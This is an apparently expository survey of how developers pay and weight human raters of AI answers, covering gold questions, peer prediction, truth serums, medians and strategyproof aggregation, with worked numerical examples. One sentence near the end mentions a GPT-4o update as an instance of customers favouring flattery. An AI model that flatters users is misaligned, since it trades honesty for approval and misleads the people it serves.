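In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue for paying raters by the quality of their answers. They say that even well-meaning raters get tired or lack expertise, and drift towards random answers that save effort if nobody assesses their work. Liu and colleagues also cite earlier studies that found noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets. The main obstacle to paying by quality is that some of this noise may be honest disagreement. On a question of taste, the developer has no correct answer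 to compare a rating with, so a careless rating can look the same as an honest but unusual one.

### Gold questions

A gold question is a test item whose answer the developer already trusts, mixed with the ordinary items. Raters don't know which items these are, so they have to treat every item as if it might be gold.

Suppose that a share g of the items is gold and that each gold question passed earns a bonus B. A careful rater passes with probability p_c and a guesser with probability p_g. Reading an item carefully costs the rater c in time and effort. Careful reading raises the expected bonus by the chance that the item is gold, times the bonus, times the improvement in the chance of passing. It is worth the effort if

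g × B × (p_c − p_g) ≥ c

Take 5% gold items, pass rates of 0.8 and 0.5, and effort worth $0.10 an item. The bonus must then be at least 0.10 / (0.05 × 0.3), or about $6.67 for each gold question passed. (These numbers, and those in the later examples, are illustrative unless the text attributes them to a study.)

If 50 of 1,000 items are gold questions, a careful rater passes about 40 of them and earns $267 in bonuses, while a guesser passes about 25 and earns $167. The $100 difference just covers the cost of reading 1,000 items. The developer pays the careful rater $267 to create that difference, but it can lower the basic rate to offset the bonuses. Deducting $6.67 for each failed gold question would give the same incentive, although the law may limit deductions from pay.

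The condition doesn't depend on other raters' answers, so careful reading is each rater's best choice whatever the others do. This guarantee is as strong as the one a VCG charge gives, and it takes far less calculation.

The guessing pass rate should be the pass rate of the best available shortcut. If a rater who always picks the longer answer would pass 70% of the gold questions, the gap shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1 and the bonus has to rise to $20. A developer can make this shortcut no better than random guessing by choosing gold questions so that the shorter answer is better in half of them.

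A harder problem to fix is that gold questions need an agreed answer, so they tend to be clear cases. A rater can get those right at a glance and choose at random on the close calls, where careful judgement is most useful. But if the developer added close calls to the gold set, raters would lose money for having tastes that differ from the developer's.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) treats such payments as a contract between a company and a rater, where the company can judge quality only by examining a limited sample of the ratings. The sample size it needs depends greatly on what it compares the ratings with.

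### Expert checks and repeated questions

A developer can ask an expert to rate some of the same items as a rater and see how often they agree, instead of planting test items. Liu and colleagues analyze this with a simple model in which the rater reads each item properly with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. A proper reading produces something like a random draw from the population's preferences rather than a "correct" answer, so if 70% of people prefer answer A, a careful rater picks A with probability 0.7.

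If p is the chance that a careful rater picks A, and p_e the chance that the expert does, the probability that they agree is

1/2 + 2η(p − 1/2)(p_e − 1/2)

With both chances at 0.7, a fully careful rater agrees with the expert 58% of the time, and a rater who flips a coin agrees 50% of the time. A rater who is careful on 80% of items and flips a coin on the rest agrees 56.4% of the time, which is very hard to tell from 58%.

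Liu and colleagues calculated how many checks a developer would need on four real preference datasets, using either the recorded preference probabilities or estimates from existing preference models. On three of them (PKU, Helpsteer and Ultra), separating a satisfactory rater from an unsatisfactory one with reasonable reliability took between 100 and 500 checked items. The fourth, Skywork, took far fewer because most of its comparisons have a clear winner. These figures are lower bounds even for a test that uses the true preference probabilities, so an ordinary inspector would need more. For a rater who produces 1,000 ratings a week, the example Liu and colleagues consider, checking a few hundred every week is infeasible. A company that could afford it could have the experts do the rating instead, but it would then need a way to assess the experts.

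One proposed check is to show the same rater some items twice. A rater who flips a coin gives the same answer both times with probability 1/2. A careful rater does so with probability 1 − δ/2, where δ measures how unstable a person's considered preferences are. The main calculations set δ to 0.02, so a careful rater repeats the same answer 99% of the time, while a rater who is careful on 80% of items repeats it 89% of the time. With 50 repeated items, the developer could pass anyone who contradicts themselves at most twice. Under the model, this rule would wrongly fail a fully careful rater about 1% of the time and wrongly pass one who is careful on 80% of items about 8% of the time.

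The effort condition shows how much the bonus depends on the choice of check. The table holds the cost of effort at $0.10 an item and the share of items checked at 5%.

| Check | Careful rater passes | Careless rater passes | Smallest bonus per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold question, against guessing | 80% | 50% | $6.67 |
| Gold question, against picking the longer answer | 80% | 70% | $20.00 |
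| Expert's opinion, where people split 70 to 30 | 58% | 50% | $25.00 |
| Same question twice | 99% | 50% | $4.08 |

Repeating questions seems to be the cheapest option, and it doesn't penalize unusual tastes, because each rater is compared only with themselves. But its advantage depends largely on the assumption that careless raters answer at random. A rater who always picks the longer answer would be perfectly consistent without reading anything. A rater who recognizes the repeated question and remembers their first choice would also be consistent. The developer can catch raters who always choose the first answer by swapping the order the second time, but swapping doesn't catch those who choose by length.

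The assumed value of δ is also optimistic. An honest person might well answer a close call differently from one day to the next. If careful raters contradicted themselves on 20% of repeated items, the smallest bonus would be $6.67, the same as for gold questions.

### Threshold bonuses and proportional pay

A developer also has to decide how the check results determine pay. In a threshold scheme, raters who pass enough checks get a fixed bonus and the rest get none. In a proportional scheme, pay rises with the share of checks passed. Economists call these binary and linear contracts.

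Liu and colleagues compare each of them with an ideal in which the developer can see exactly how careful a rater is and pay for that directly. Without that ideal, pay depends partly on luck. With the expert checks above, 50 checks at $25 each would give a careful rater $725 on average and a guesser $625, but the guesser would earn more than the careful rater nearly one time in five. Raters who dislike risk need extra pay to accept this uncertainty, and that extra pay is the cost of imperfect monitoring. More checks reduce it by making pay less random.

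The developer's shortfall from the ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/n under proportional pay, where n is the number of checked items, but only in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under a threshold bonus. Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the shortfall to 25% of its earlier size under proportional pay and to about 44% under a threshold bonus. Liu and colleagues also prove that no other contract can improve on the 1/n rate.

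The threshold bonus does worse because it rewards extra care only near the cut-off. A rater who is certain to pass or certain to fail gains nothing by reading more closely. The rater's best response is to aim slightly above the threshold for safety. An earlier result by other economists favoured threshold bonuses, but it assumed that workers choose from a few fixed levels of effort. A model in which effort varies continuously seems closer to the real job, since a rater can read a little more or a little less carefully.

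The two rates also depend on how informative each check is. Fisher information measures this as how much one observation reveals about an unknown quantity. For a rater who is careful on 90% of items, one repeated question (with δ at 0.02) provides about 165 times as much Fisher information as one expert check on an item that splits people 70 to 30. Under proportional pay, the developer would need about 165 times as many expert checks as repeated questions to get the same result.

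If raters don't mind risk, most of this is unnecessary. Liu and colleagues show that proportional pay then reaches the ideal with any number of checks, even one, because only the average payment affects a rater's decision. But the stakes on a single check may have to be very large, and the basic pay may have to be negative to balance them.

The theory has not been tested on real raters. The datasets supply the preference probabilities, but Liu and colleagues chose the formulas for how much raters dislike effort and risk.

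### Scoring raters against each other

Peer prediction scores a rater by how informative their answers are about other raters' answers. It does not require trusted answers or repeated questions. The simplest version, output agreement, pays two raters whenever they give the same answer to the same item.

Under output agreement, a rater who prefers the blunt answer but expects most people to prefer the polite one will earn more by choosing the polite one. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) show in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that honesty pays exactly when a rater's view, whatever it is, is also the one the other rater is most likely to hold. People with minority tastes don't meet this condition. Raters can also collect the full reward by all answering "A" every time.

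In 2004 the psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, in which each person gives their own answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. If raters predict on average that 20% will prefer the blunt answer, and 30% do, those who chose it score ln(0.3/0.2), or about 0.41, while those who chose the polite answer score ln(0.7/0.8), or about −0.13. A separate part of the score rewards accurate predictions. Raters can expect to score best by answering honestly because people tend to treat their own preference as evidence about others. Someone who likes the blunt answer expects it to be more popular than the average person predicts, and so expects it to score well.

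Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) point out in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that the original scheme needs an infinite crowd to guarantee that honesty is an equilibrium. Later versions work with as few as three people. All of these schemes require a forecast with every answer, which is a lot of extra work for a rater who is already tempted to skip the reading.

Another line of work avoids forecasts by comparing raters over several items. Liu and Chen (2017), in *Sequential Peer Prediction*, use a rule that Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh published in 2013. Two raters share one item and each also rates other items that the partner does not see. If a_1 and a_2 are the shares of those other items on which each of them answered "A", the score on the shared item is

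score = (1 if they agree, otherwise 0) − a_1a_2 − (1 − a_1)(1 − a_2)

The subtracted terms are how often the two raters would agree by chance, given how often each rater gives each answer. Suppose honest, careful raters agree on 70% of shared items, and "A" and "B" are equally common overall.

| What the raters do | Agreement on a shared item | Agreement expected by chance | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
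| Both read and answer honestly | 70% | 50% | 0.2 |
| One always answers "A", the other is honest | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| One guesses, the other is honest | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Both always answer "A" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Both reverse all their honest answers | 70% | 50% | 0.2 |

If effort still costs $0.10 an item, a payment of $0.50 per point is enough to cover it. A rater gains $0.25 for each match and loses $0.25 for each mismatch, so the bonus averages $0.10 an item for a careful rater and zero for a guesser. The stakes are much smaller than $6.67 per gold question because every item counts towards the bonus. However, the developer has to buy at least two ratings of every item. If only 5% of the items had more than one rating, the payment would have to be $10 per point.

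Liu and Chen show that a developer can also set the bonus without knowing how hard the work is or how accurate the raters are. If each rater is right with probability p, two raters match with probability p² + (1 − p)², so the developer can infer p from the match rate. A match rate of 70% implies that each rater is right about 82% of the time. The developer can then try different bonuses and see how each affects accuracy. Raters who expect to return might shirk to drive the bonus up, so Liu and Chen split the crowd into two groups to weaken that incentive.

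This inference assumes that each item has a right answer. The same 70% could come from a population in which everyone reads carefully and 82% prefer one of the answers. The developer would then wrongly conclude that the raters could do better, and a bigger bonus would not improve the answers.

Peer prediction also gives a weaker guarantee than gold questions. Honesty is a Nash equilibrium, meaning it is best for each rater if the others are honest, but it is not the only one. If the other raters choose at random without reading the answers, a rater who reads them is compared with random choices and gains nothing from the effort. The last row of the table shows another equilibrium, in which everyone says the opposite of what they think. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) proves that, for a large class of schemes, honesty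 can never pay strictly more than such relabelling unless the developer knows in advance how people's answers are distributed. A whole workforce is unlikely to agree to reverse its answers, but a single rater may have good reason to reverse their own.

### Raters with minority tastes

Suppose a careful, sincere rater has tastes opposite to most people's and agrees with them on only 30% of items. The scoring rule gives this rater 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 points per item. Reversing every answer would raise agreement to 70% and the score to 0.2. At $0.50 per point, the rater would earn $0.20 more per item by lying, or $200 more over 1,000 items. Guessing without reading the items would also pay more than answering honestly, since guessing scores zero.

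The rule fails here because it assumes positive correlation, meaning that one rater's preference for A makes it more likely that another prefers A too. That assumption is reasonable for questions with a right answer, such as whether a photograph shows a dog, but often false for humour, politeness, religion and politics. Even a rater who agrees with the majority on most topics can answer honestly on those and report the majority's preference only where their own views are unpopular.

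The harm to the developer's data can be severe. If 80% of raters prefer short answers and 20% prefer long ones, honest ratings would put the two answers 1.39 apart on the reward model's scale. But if the 20% learn from their poor scores to vote with the majority, the ratings become unanimous, and the fitted gap becomes as large as the developer's software allows. The raters' scores would all look excellent because all the raters agree. If the developer had hired a varied group to hear a range of views, the payments would have led the minority to hide theirs.

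One possible fix is to compare raters only with people who share their tastes. But the developer would need to know who those people are, and a rater could claim to belong to whichever group is easiest to predict.

Another rule, called correlated agreement, first estimates which pairs of answers tend to occur together on the same item, then rewards those pairs even if the two answers differ. If a developer made that estimate separately for each pair of raters, it would find that the minority rater's "B" usually goes with a partner's "A" and count that combination as a match. The sincere minority rater would then score 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. Zhang and colleagues mention an extension of the rule to raters who differ from one another.

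However, this repair rewards the minority rater for reading carefully without adding a financial reason to be honest. If that rater reversed every answer, the developer would estimate an ordinary positive correlation and again award 0.2. A rater who does not want to steer the model will presumably answer honestly anyway, because it is simpler. This may be good enough for the problem of low effort. Estimating the correlations also requires many shared items for each pair of raters.

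In principle, the Bayesian truth serum handles minority opinions better, because it rewards answers that are more common than raters predicted, and a rare answer can still be that. Asking the same rater twice avoids the problem.

### Bonuses that don't rise in step with the score

The usual guarantee for peer prediction concerns a rater's average score, so it applies if pay rises in proportion to the score and the rater doesn't mind risk. Companies often prefer to pay a bonus for scores above a threshold, and Zhang and colleagues show that the guarantee can then fail.

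The peer truth serum, a version of output agreement that pays more for matching on rare answers, illustrates their point. The payment for a match is one divided by how common the answer is. Suppose 10% of items deserve a "problem" flag, so matching on "problem" pays 10 and matching on "fine" pays about 1.1. Two honest raters both say "problem" on 5% of items and both say "fine" on 85%, so an honest rater earns 1.44 per item on average. A rater who always says "problem" earns only 1.0 on average, but has a 10% chance of the top score, compared with 5% for an honest rater. If the developer pays a bonus only for the top score, a rater doubles their chance of the bonus by flagging everything.

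Zhang and colleagues look for schemes in which a rater who answers honestly is at least as likely to score at or above any given level as one who lies. They call this property stochastically dominant truthfulness. If the other raters are honest, it ensures that honesty is best for anyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one, whatever their attitude to risk and however the score determines the bonus.

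A simple way to do this is to hold a lottery for a fixed prize, with the chance of winning proportional to the score. In the example, a score of 10 would always win and a score of 5 would win half the time. An honest rater then wins with probability 14.4%, and one who always says "problem" wins with probability 10%. With only one prize, a rater's best strategy is to maximize the chance of winning it. The drawback is that a careful rater may lose by bad luck and a careless one may win. Zhang and colleagues reduce this randomness by dividing the items into several batches and holding a separate lottery for each.

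They also propose a rule called enforced agreement for items with two possible answers. The developer fixes in advance how many times each answer should appear. If that is 50 out of 100 and a rater says "A" 60 times, the scheme changes ten of those to "B" at random before counting matches, so raters can no longer gain by overusing the popular answer. Among the schemes with the stronger guarantee, this one responded most reliably to changes in effort in most of their tests with two-answer items, even when the developer assumed an even split. That assumption suits pairwise comparisons, since the developer can shuffle which answer appears first. Enforced agreement still requires positive correlation between raters, so it doesn't help a rater whose preferences are in the minority.

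### Occasional checks against trusted answers

Gao and colleagues argue that a developer with any access to trusted answers should drop peer prediction and rely on occasional checks. Their main example is peer grading, in which students mark each other's essays and a teaching assistant re-marks a few.

Their objection starts from the observation that people can see more than one thing about an item. A student can judge an essay by reading it or by glancing at its length, layout and grammatical mistakes. Glancing takes almost no effort, and other students who glance will see the same thing. Earlier proofs that honesty is the most rewarding equilibrium assumed that each person has only one piece of information per item, so they don't account for glancing.

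The length of an AI model's answers could play the same role. Suppose that every rater picks the longer answer and that the developer shuffles the order of the answers. The raters agree on every shared item, while their expected agreement by chance is still 50%. Each rater scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, compared with 0.2 for honest work, and saves the effort of reading. The raters don't need to coordinate, because anyone in a hurry would notice length.

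Gao and colleagues prove that this problem affects every scheme that relies only on raters' reports and doesn't require the developer to know how those reports should be distributed. If careful reading takes effort, there are always situations in which all raters would be better off using a worthless signal that is easier to observe. When the easy signal happens to have the same statistical pattern as the real one, the scheme has no way to distinguish them, so both earn the same score and raters save effort by using the easy one.

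A trusted answer breaks the tie because it matches the careful reading, not the length. Using trusted checks on some items and flat pay for the rest requires no more checking than combining those checks with peer scores on the rest, and usually less. Gao and colleagues prove this, under mild conditions, for every combined scheme of this type that they know of.

Peer scores can increase the amount of checking a developer needs, because they reward raters for matching the group, whatever the group is doing. In the earlier example, with a $6.67 bonus and no peer scores, checking 5% of items is enough to make careful reading worthwhile. Suppose the developer adds peer scores at $0.50 per point on the unchecked items. If everyone else goes by length, a rater who does the same earns $0.25 on each of those items, while one who reads carefully earns nothing on them because their answers no longer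 match the crowd's. The developer then has to check about 16% of items to make it worthwhile for a rater to break away. Even if the developer only wants honest work by everyone to pay better than shortcuts by everyone, it has to check about 12%.

The paper's subtitle, *Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse*, is a stronger claim than its theorems support, and another version has the milder title *Incentivizing evaluation with peer prediction and limited access to ground truth*. The theorems are about the number of checks needed and ignore the cost of rewards. That is reasonable when the reward is a grade or a badge, but a developer who pays cash faces a trade-off, because checking 1% of items instead of 5% would raise the smallest bonus from $6.67 to $33.33. The result also covers only how raters would do in each equilibrium, not which one they would reach, and experiments with people have given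 mixed results on that question.

*Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022) studies raters who begin without a plan and adjust to the payments they receive. For items with two possible signals, it proves that raters who learn according to a certain family of rules settle on honest reporting under correlated agreement. This makes the bad equilibria less worrying in that setting, but the proof doesn't cover a second signal that takes less effort to observe, such as length. Raters who learn from their payments might learn to use it.

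Gao and colleagues describe another reply, from Luca de Alfaro and colleagues, who arrange raters in a hierarchy. Their scheme checks the raters at the top against trusted answers, and checks the raters below against the answers of those above them. Honest reporting is then the only equilibrium, as long as the incentives at the top are strong enough and raters know which level they are on. A few checks against trusted answers can therefore be enough for a large workforce.

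In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan apply this line of thought to RLHF. In their model, a rater chooses how much effort to make and whether to report truthfully, and the preferences follow the same assumptions as the reward model. They name three properties that a good scheme should have. Uninformed Equilibrium Incompatibility presumably excludes equilibria in which raters answer without looking. ω-Bayes–Nash Incentive Compatibility is a version of the condition that honesty should be best when others are honest, and Effort Competitiveness concerns the reward for effort. They propose Acyclic Peer Agreement, which they "hope to prove" satisfies all three. This is still a research plan, and the existing theory of peer prediction gives some reason to expect the proof to be difficult.

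The argument for occasional checks is strongest where a trusted answer exists, for example on whether a summary is accurate or an answer follows its instructions. On questions of taste, where developers most need human ratings, the trusted answer is just another person's opinion, and checking against it penalizes raters with minority tastes, as peer scores do. Interest in peer prediction is also spreading to a setting without human raters. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses it to evaluate and train language models.

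### What quality pay does to a rater who wants to steer the model

Liu and colleagues model raters who misreport at random to save effort. Their model leaves out strategic raters, who misreport to sway the result and are studied in other work. Paying for quality can still affect strategic raters, because lying can lower their pay.

Under the gold-question scheme with 5% gold items, a rater who gives the opposite of their honest answer passes a gold item 20% of the time instead of 80%. Each lie costs them 0.05 × 0.6 × $6.67, or $0.20 on average. Under the peer score at $0.50 per point, switching from the majority answer to the minority one also costs $0.20. That may well be more than a lie is worth to a rater in a pool of a thousand, where one person can hardly affect the model, but it may be far too little in a pool of three. A VCG charge would adjust to the difference, because it depends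 on how much the report affects others.

The penalty for lying also disappears on contested political and moral topics, where a strategic rater is most likely to lie. Developers rarely have gold questions on these topics, so false ratings don't reduce a rater's pay. Repeated questions don't help either, because a rater who favours one political party on every item will be more consistent than an honest rater who thinks about each answer afresh.

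Peer scores do cover contested topics, but they penalise raters for disagreeing with the majority, and an honest dissenter loses as much as a liar who gives the same answers. A rater who lies to match the majority gains. If 70 of 100 raters agree to favour one side on every political item, each of them matches a randomly chosen partner about 70% of the time and earns the full honest score of 0.2, while the 30 who sincerely disagree score −0.2.

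## The case for combining ratings differently and leaving money out

A developer could leave raters' pay alone and instead combine their ratings in a way that gives them nothing to gain by lying. Nobody would then have to calculate or collect a charge. Kleine Buening and colleagues take this approach in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, on the grounds that payments are "often impractical in real-world applications". Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, object that payments involve complicated billing. Both objections seem stronger for volunteers and casual users than for contract workers, whom the developer already pays.

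### Why a median resists exaggeration

Suppose five raters have true positions of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each wants the model as close as possible to their own position. The developer can place the model at the mean of their reports or at the median, the middle report. (Numerical examples in this section are illustrative unless attributed to a paper.)

| What the raters report | Mean | Median |
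|---|---|---|
| Everyone tells the truth | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| The rater at 0.6 reports 1 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| The rater at 0.9 reports 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| The rater at 0.6 reports 0 | 0.36 | 0.30 |

Under the mean, the rater at 0.6 gains by reporting 1. Under the median, that lie changes nothing, because 0.4 is still the middle report. This rater can move the median only by reporting a number below 0.4, which moves the model further from 0.6. The rater at 0.4 already gets their ideal model. Nobody can gain by lying, so the median is strategyproof.

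Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, trace this result to the economist Hervé Moulin and note that it also holds for groups, so no set of raters can all gain by coordinating their lies. A VCG charge does not prevent this. But raters can use false identities to manipulate the median as well as a VCG charge. If the rater at 0.9 opens two more accounts and reports 1 from both, the median rises to 0.6.

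Using the median instead of the mean can increase the raters' total loss. If each rater's loss is the squared distance to the model, the total is 0.308 with the mean and 0.340 with the median. If the loss is the plain distance, the median gives the lowest possible total.

The comparison also changes if raters would lie under the mean. If all five exaggerate as much as they can, they report 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the model ends up at 0.4, where the median would also have put it. In this example, the median's only advantage is that the developer learns what the raters think.

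### How ordinary training rewards lies

AI answers differ in many ways at once, so raters' preferences rarely fit on a single line. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that an ordinary reward model, if fitted to unlimited comparisons and free to give each answer any score, would rank the answers by a voting rule called Borda count. This rule scores each answer by the chance that a random rater prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative.

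Under this rule, a rater can help one answer by lying about two others. Suppose three raters rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. Each rater's judgement of a pair gives one win to the preferred answer, so A gets 6 wins, B gets 7 and C gets 2, and B has the highest score. If two of the first three raters still rank A first but falsely claim to prefer C to B, B falls to 5 wins, C rises to 4, and A has the highest score with 6.

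Kleine Buening and colleagues give a similar example for methods that estimate each rater's preferences separately. They assume that a rater values an answer by adding up its feature scores, each multiplied by the weight that rater gives the feature. The features could be concision and warmth, with one rater caring only about concision and the other only about warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while answer B scores 0.75 on concision and 0 on warmth. A is worth 1 to the two raters together and B is worth 0.75, so a developer maximizing the total chooses A. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as strongly as they like concision, A's reported total drops to 0.5 while B's stays at 0.75, so the developer chooses B. The first rater's true benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, but the true total falls from 1 to 0.75.

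The damage can be much worse when the lie concerns a feature that nobody cares about. Suppose one answer suits almost everyone, and another, full of footnotes, is very slightly better for one rater. If that rater claims to love footnotes, the developer may choose the second answer, which is worth almost nothing to anybody. This is the basis for the claim in the published abstract that one strategic rater can cause "arbitrarily large misalignment with social welfare".

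The proof relies on a case in which the other raters' preferences are so mild that one report at the maximum permitted strength outweighs all of theirs combined. Putting every rater's preferences on the same scale before adding them up would block this particular lie if there were at least three raters, but it would also discard real differences in how much people care.

### The price of a fully strategyproof rule

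A strategyproof method removes every incentive to lie. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k raters, any such method that uses no payments can in the worst case deliver only 1/k of the total benefit that the best model would have given them.

The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a result from the 1970s about voting. If people may rank the options in any order and at least three options can win, the only strategyproof rule is a dictatorship, in which one fixed person decides. Allowing the rule to use chance adds only lotteries over dictatorships and over rules that always choose between the same two options.

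Suppose ten raters each have a different favourite model, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else. All ten have the same second choice, worth 0.99 to each. The second choice is worth 9.9 in total, while any single rater's favourite is worth only about 1. A rule that lets one rater decide therefore loses about nine tenths of the possible benefit, whether it picks the rater at random or in advance. A rule limited to two fixed options does no better unless the shared second choice is one of them.

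The bound does not measure how much a typical group of raters would lose. It also assumes that raters could have any preferences. The bound does not apply to the median, because raters on a line always prefer the nearer of two models on the same side of them.

### A median of reward models

To extend the median to many features, Kleine Buening and colleagues propose an algorithm called Pessimistic Median of MLEs. For each rater, the developer estimates the set of weights that best fits that rater's comparisons (the maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE), along with a margin of error. The developer then takes the median weight for each feature. Because the estimates are uncertain, many medians are possible, so the developer judges each possible model by its benefit under the median least favourable to it, and trains the one with the highest benefit.

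The method works only if the developer can adjust each feature without affecting the others. The best model then has as much as possible of every feature with a positive median weight and as little as possible of every feature with a negative one. In effect, raters vote on the direction for each feature, so claiming to feel more strongly gains them nothing. The example with concision and warmth doesn't meet this condition, because the more concise answer is also the colder one. Such trade-offs seem common. A thorough answer is usually longer, and a cautious one is often less helpful.

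If the developer knew every rater's weights exactly, the rule would be strategyproof. With estimated weights, a rater who slightly likes a feature may exaggerate to stop the developer from mistaking a weak preference for a dislike. The possible gain from lying is, with high probability, at most a constant times

κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per rater, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. Asking four times as many questions halves the bound. The factor κ measures coverage, meaning how well the rater's questions reveal their opinion of every model the developer might train. Most guarantees in this field need good coverage only of the best model. This one needs it for all of them, because a liar could push the developer towards any model. Raters cannot manipulate κ, which depends on the questions and not on the answers.

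The bound on the total benefit lost has two parts. The first shrinks as more raters join. The second grows in proportion to the number of raters and shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons each one makes. To double the number of raters without increasing the second part, the developer would need four times as many comparisons from each. This suits a small panel of committed raters better than a large crowd who each answer a few questions.

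The first part also depends on the median weight approaching the average as the pool grows. That happens if opinion is symmetric around the average, but not in general. Suppose 60% of people give a feature a weight of 0.2 and 40% give it −0.8. The median is 0.2 and the average is −0.2, so the developer increases a feature that it should reduce, however many raters it recruits. This example seems to contradict the supporting lemma in the March 2025 version, which covers lopsided populations. That version contains no experiments, so it provides no evidence of how the algorithm performs with real ratings.

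### Voting question by question

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) achieve exact strategyproofness by setting aside the problem of estimating people's preferences from noisy ratings. They describe each model by its impact, meaning its average effect on people across all the questions it will face. A person's benefit from the model is then a weighted sum of the components of that impact.

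Under the proposed rule, raters vote separately on each question the model will have to answer, and the developer counts only which option each rater prefers. In one version, the developer picks a rater at random for each question, and the model gives the answer that rater voted for. If 70 of 100 raters vote for A, the model answers A 70% of the time. A rater who votes against their own preference moves that figure one percentage point away from what they want. The developer may give some raters more weight than others, but it must set the weights before it sees any votes.

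Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can reproduce the average effect of the lottery, either exactly or as closely as the developer likes, so the developer does not need to keep a hundred models and choose among them.

They also prove that ordinary RLHF approaches this rule if raters always choose the option they prefer and the training questions match those the model will face in use. A rater would then gain nothing by lying. This is consistent with the Borda example because the developer there picks the answer with the highest score, while here the model chooses between two options with probabilities set by the fitted scores. The result doesn't necessarily apply if the developer pushes the model further towards high-scoring answers, as in the earlier example where training turned a 73% preference into an 88% answer rate.

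Vote counts don't measure how much people care. If nine raters each gain 1 from answer A and the tenth loses 20, answer B is better for the group by 11, but the lottery picks A 90% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss from such cases, relative to the best achievable total, has no upper limit.

They then calculated the loss using real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and AI answers. The choices about AI answers came from 2,387 people. In all four datasets, the lottery lost a limited share of the best possible benefit. In the kidney and food data, people's preferences mostly pointed the same way but differed in strength. However, the researchers inferred strength from how consistently people chose, so the loss could be larger under another measure.

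### Weights that follow accuracy

Hao and Duan keep the average but change each rater's weight in it. In their 2024 model, raters state a probability that one answer is better than another. The developer trains a model on the weighted average of these reports, releases it, and observes which answer customers actually prefer. It then multiplies each rater's weight by

1 − α × (the rater's average squared error)

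where α sets how quickly weights fall. Someone who reports 0.6 has an error of 0.16 if customers prefer the first answer and 0.36 if they prefer the second. If that rater really believes the chance is 60%, the expected error is 0.24. Reporting 0.8 would raise it to 0.28, and reporting 1 would raise it to 0.40. A rater who wants to keep as much weight as possible therefore reports their true belief.

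The formula has to be chosen carefully because some formulas reward misreporting. Hao and Duan's later paper considers a scheme that gives a rater a weight of 1 for an error of at most 0.2, 0.5 for a larger error of up to 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A rater who believes the probability is 0.6 can expect a weight of 0.3 from an honest report and 0.6 from reporting 0.8. Bonuses for reaching a quality threshold can create the same incentive to misreport.

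Hao and Duan measure performance by regret, the developer's total squared error minus that of the most accurate single rater. Under their rule, regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so the average regret per round falls towards zero. With plain averaging, regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, because the developer never learns which raters to trust.

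The guarantee becomes useful only after many rounds. The later paper limits total regret to 3√(T ln N / 2) for N raters and T rounds. With five raters and 100 weekly rounds, that is 0.27 per round, while a developer who ignored the raters and always assumed 50% would have an error of only 0.25. After 10,000 rounds the limit is 0.027 per round. Actual regret can be much lower than the limit, and it fell steadily in the 2024 simulations, but those used randomly generated preferences and outcomes.

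A more serious problem is that the 2024 paper defines accuracy, even on questions of taste, as predicting what customers will prefer. Hao and Duan assume that raters treat their own preference as the probability that customers will agree. But a rater who knows that most customers disagree would keep more weight by reporting the majority's preference. Output agreement creates the same incentive, except that an honest dissenter there loses pay instead of influence. Customers may also favour flattery, as OpenAI's GPT‑4o update showed.

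The later paper moves to questions with factual answers, such as whether a road is congested. The developer can later check raters' answers against official data, including readings from nearly 40,000 traffic sensors in California. Hao and Duan acknowledge that ordinary crowdsourcing lacks this kind of verification. In this form, the method works much like gold questions, except that the developer learns the correct answers only after the raters have responded.

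Both papers also assume that raters want weight for its own sake, and this affects which rules count as truthful. The 2024 paper finds that raters have a reason to lie even under the median, because it assumes they want the developer to select their own report, so they all converge on the same number. Raters who care about the model itself would behave differently. Kleine Buening and colleagues make the related criticism that raters care about the final model, not just the estimate of people's preferences.

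A rater who wants to steer the model could gain weight by answering most questions honestly, then use it by misreporting on the few they care about. With five raters, 100 rounds and 50 questions a round, the recommended α is about 0.12. A rater who believes 0.6 and reports 1 on a single question then expects to lose about 0.04% of their weight. But if the five raters have equal weights, the lie moves the combined answer to that question by eight percentage points.

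The weight is itself a personalized incentive that uses influence instead of money. It differs from rater to rater and goes down when a report turns out badly, like a deduction from pay. In the later paper, the quantity being updated is called a "weight or payment". Influence has the practical advantage that the developer can take it away without having to collect money from the rater. But it motivates only people who want it, and a contract worker with no stake in the model may be happy to lose it. Changing one rater's weight also changes the model that all the raters get.

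### What payments buy and what they cost

The table compares a median with the earlier example of a VCG charge, which had three raters at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 and squared losses.

| | VCG charge | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the model | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Raters' total loss from the model | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Total charges | 0.13 | 0 |
| Loss plus charges | 0.39 | 0.29 |

The charge produces a better model, but the raters as a group are worse off unless they get most of the money back. A full refund, which is possible in this example, leaves them 0.03 better off than they would be without the charge. The rater at 0.9 slightly prefers the charge even without a refund, losing 0.24 in total instead of 0.25.

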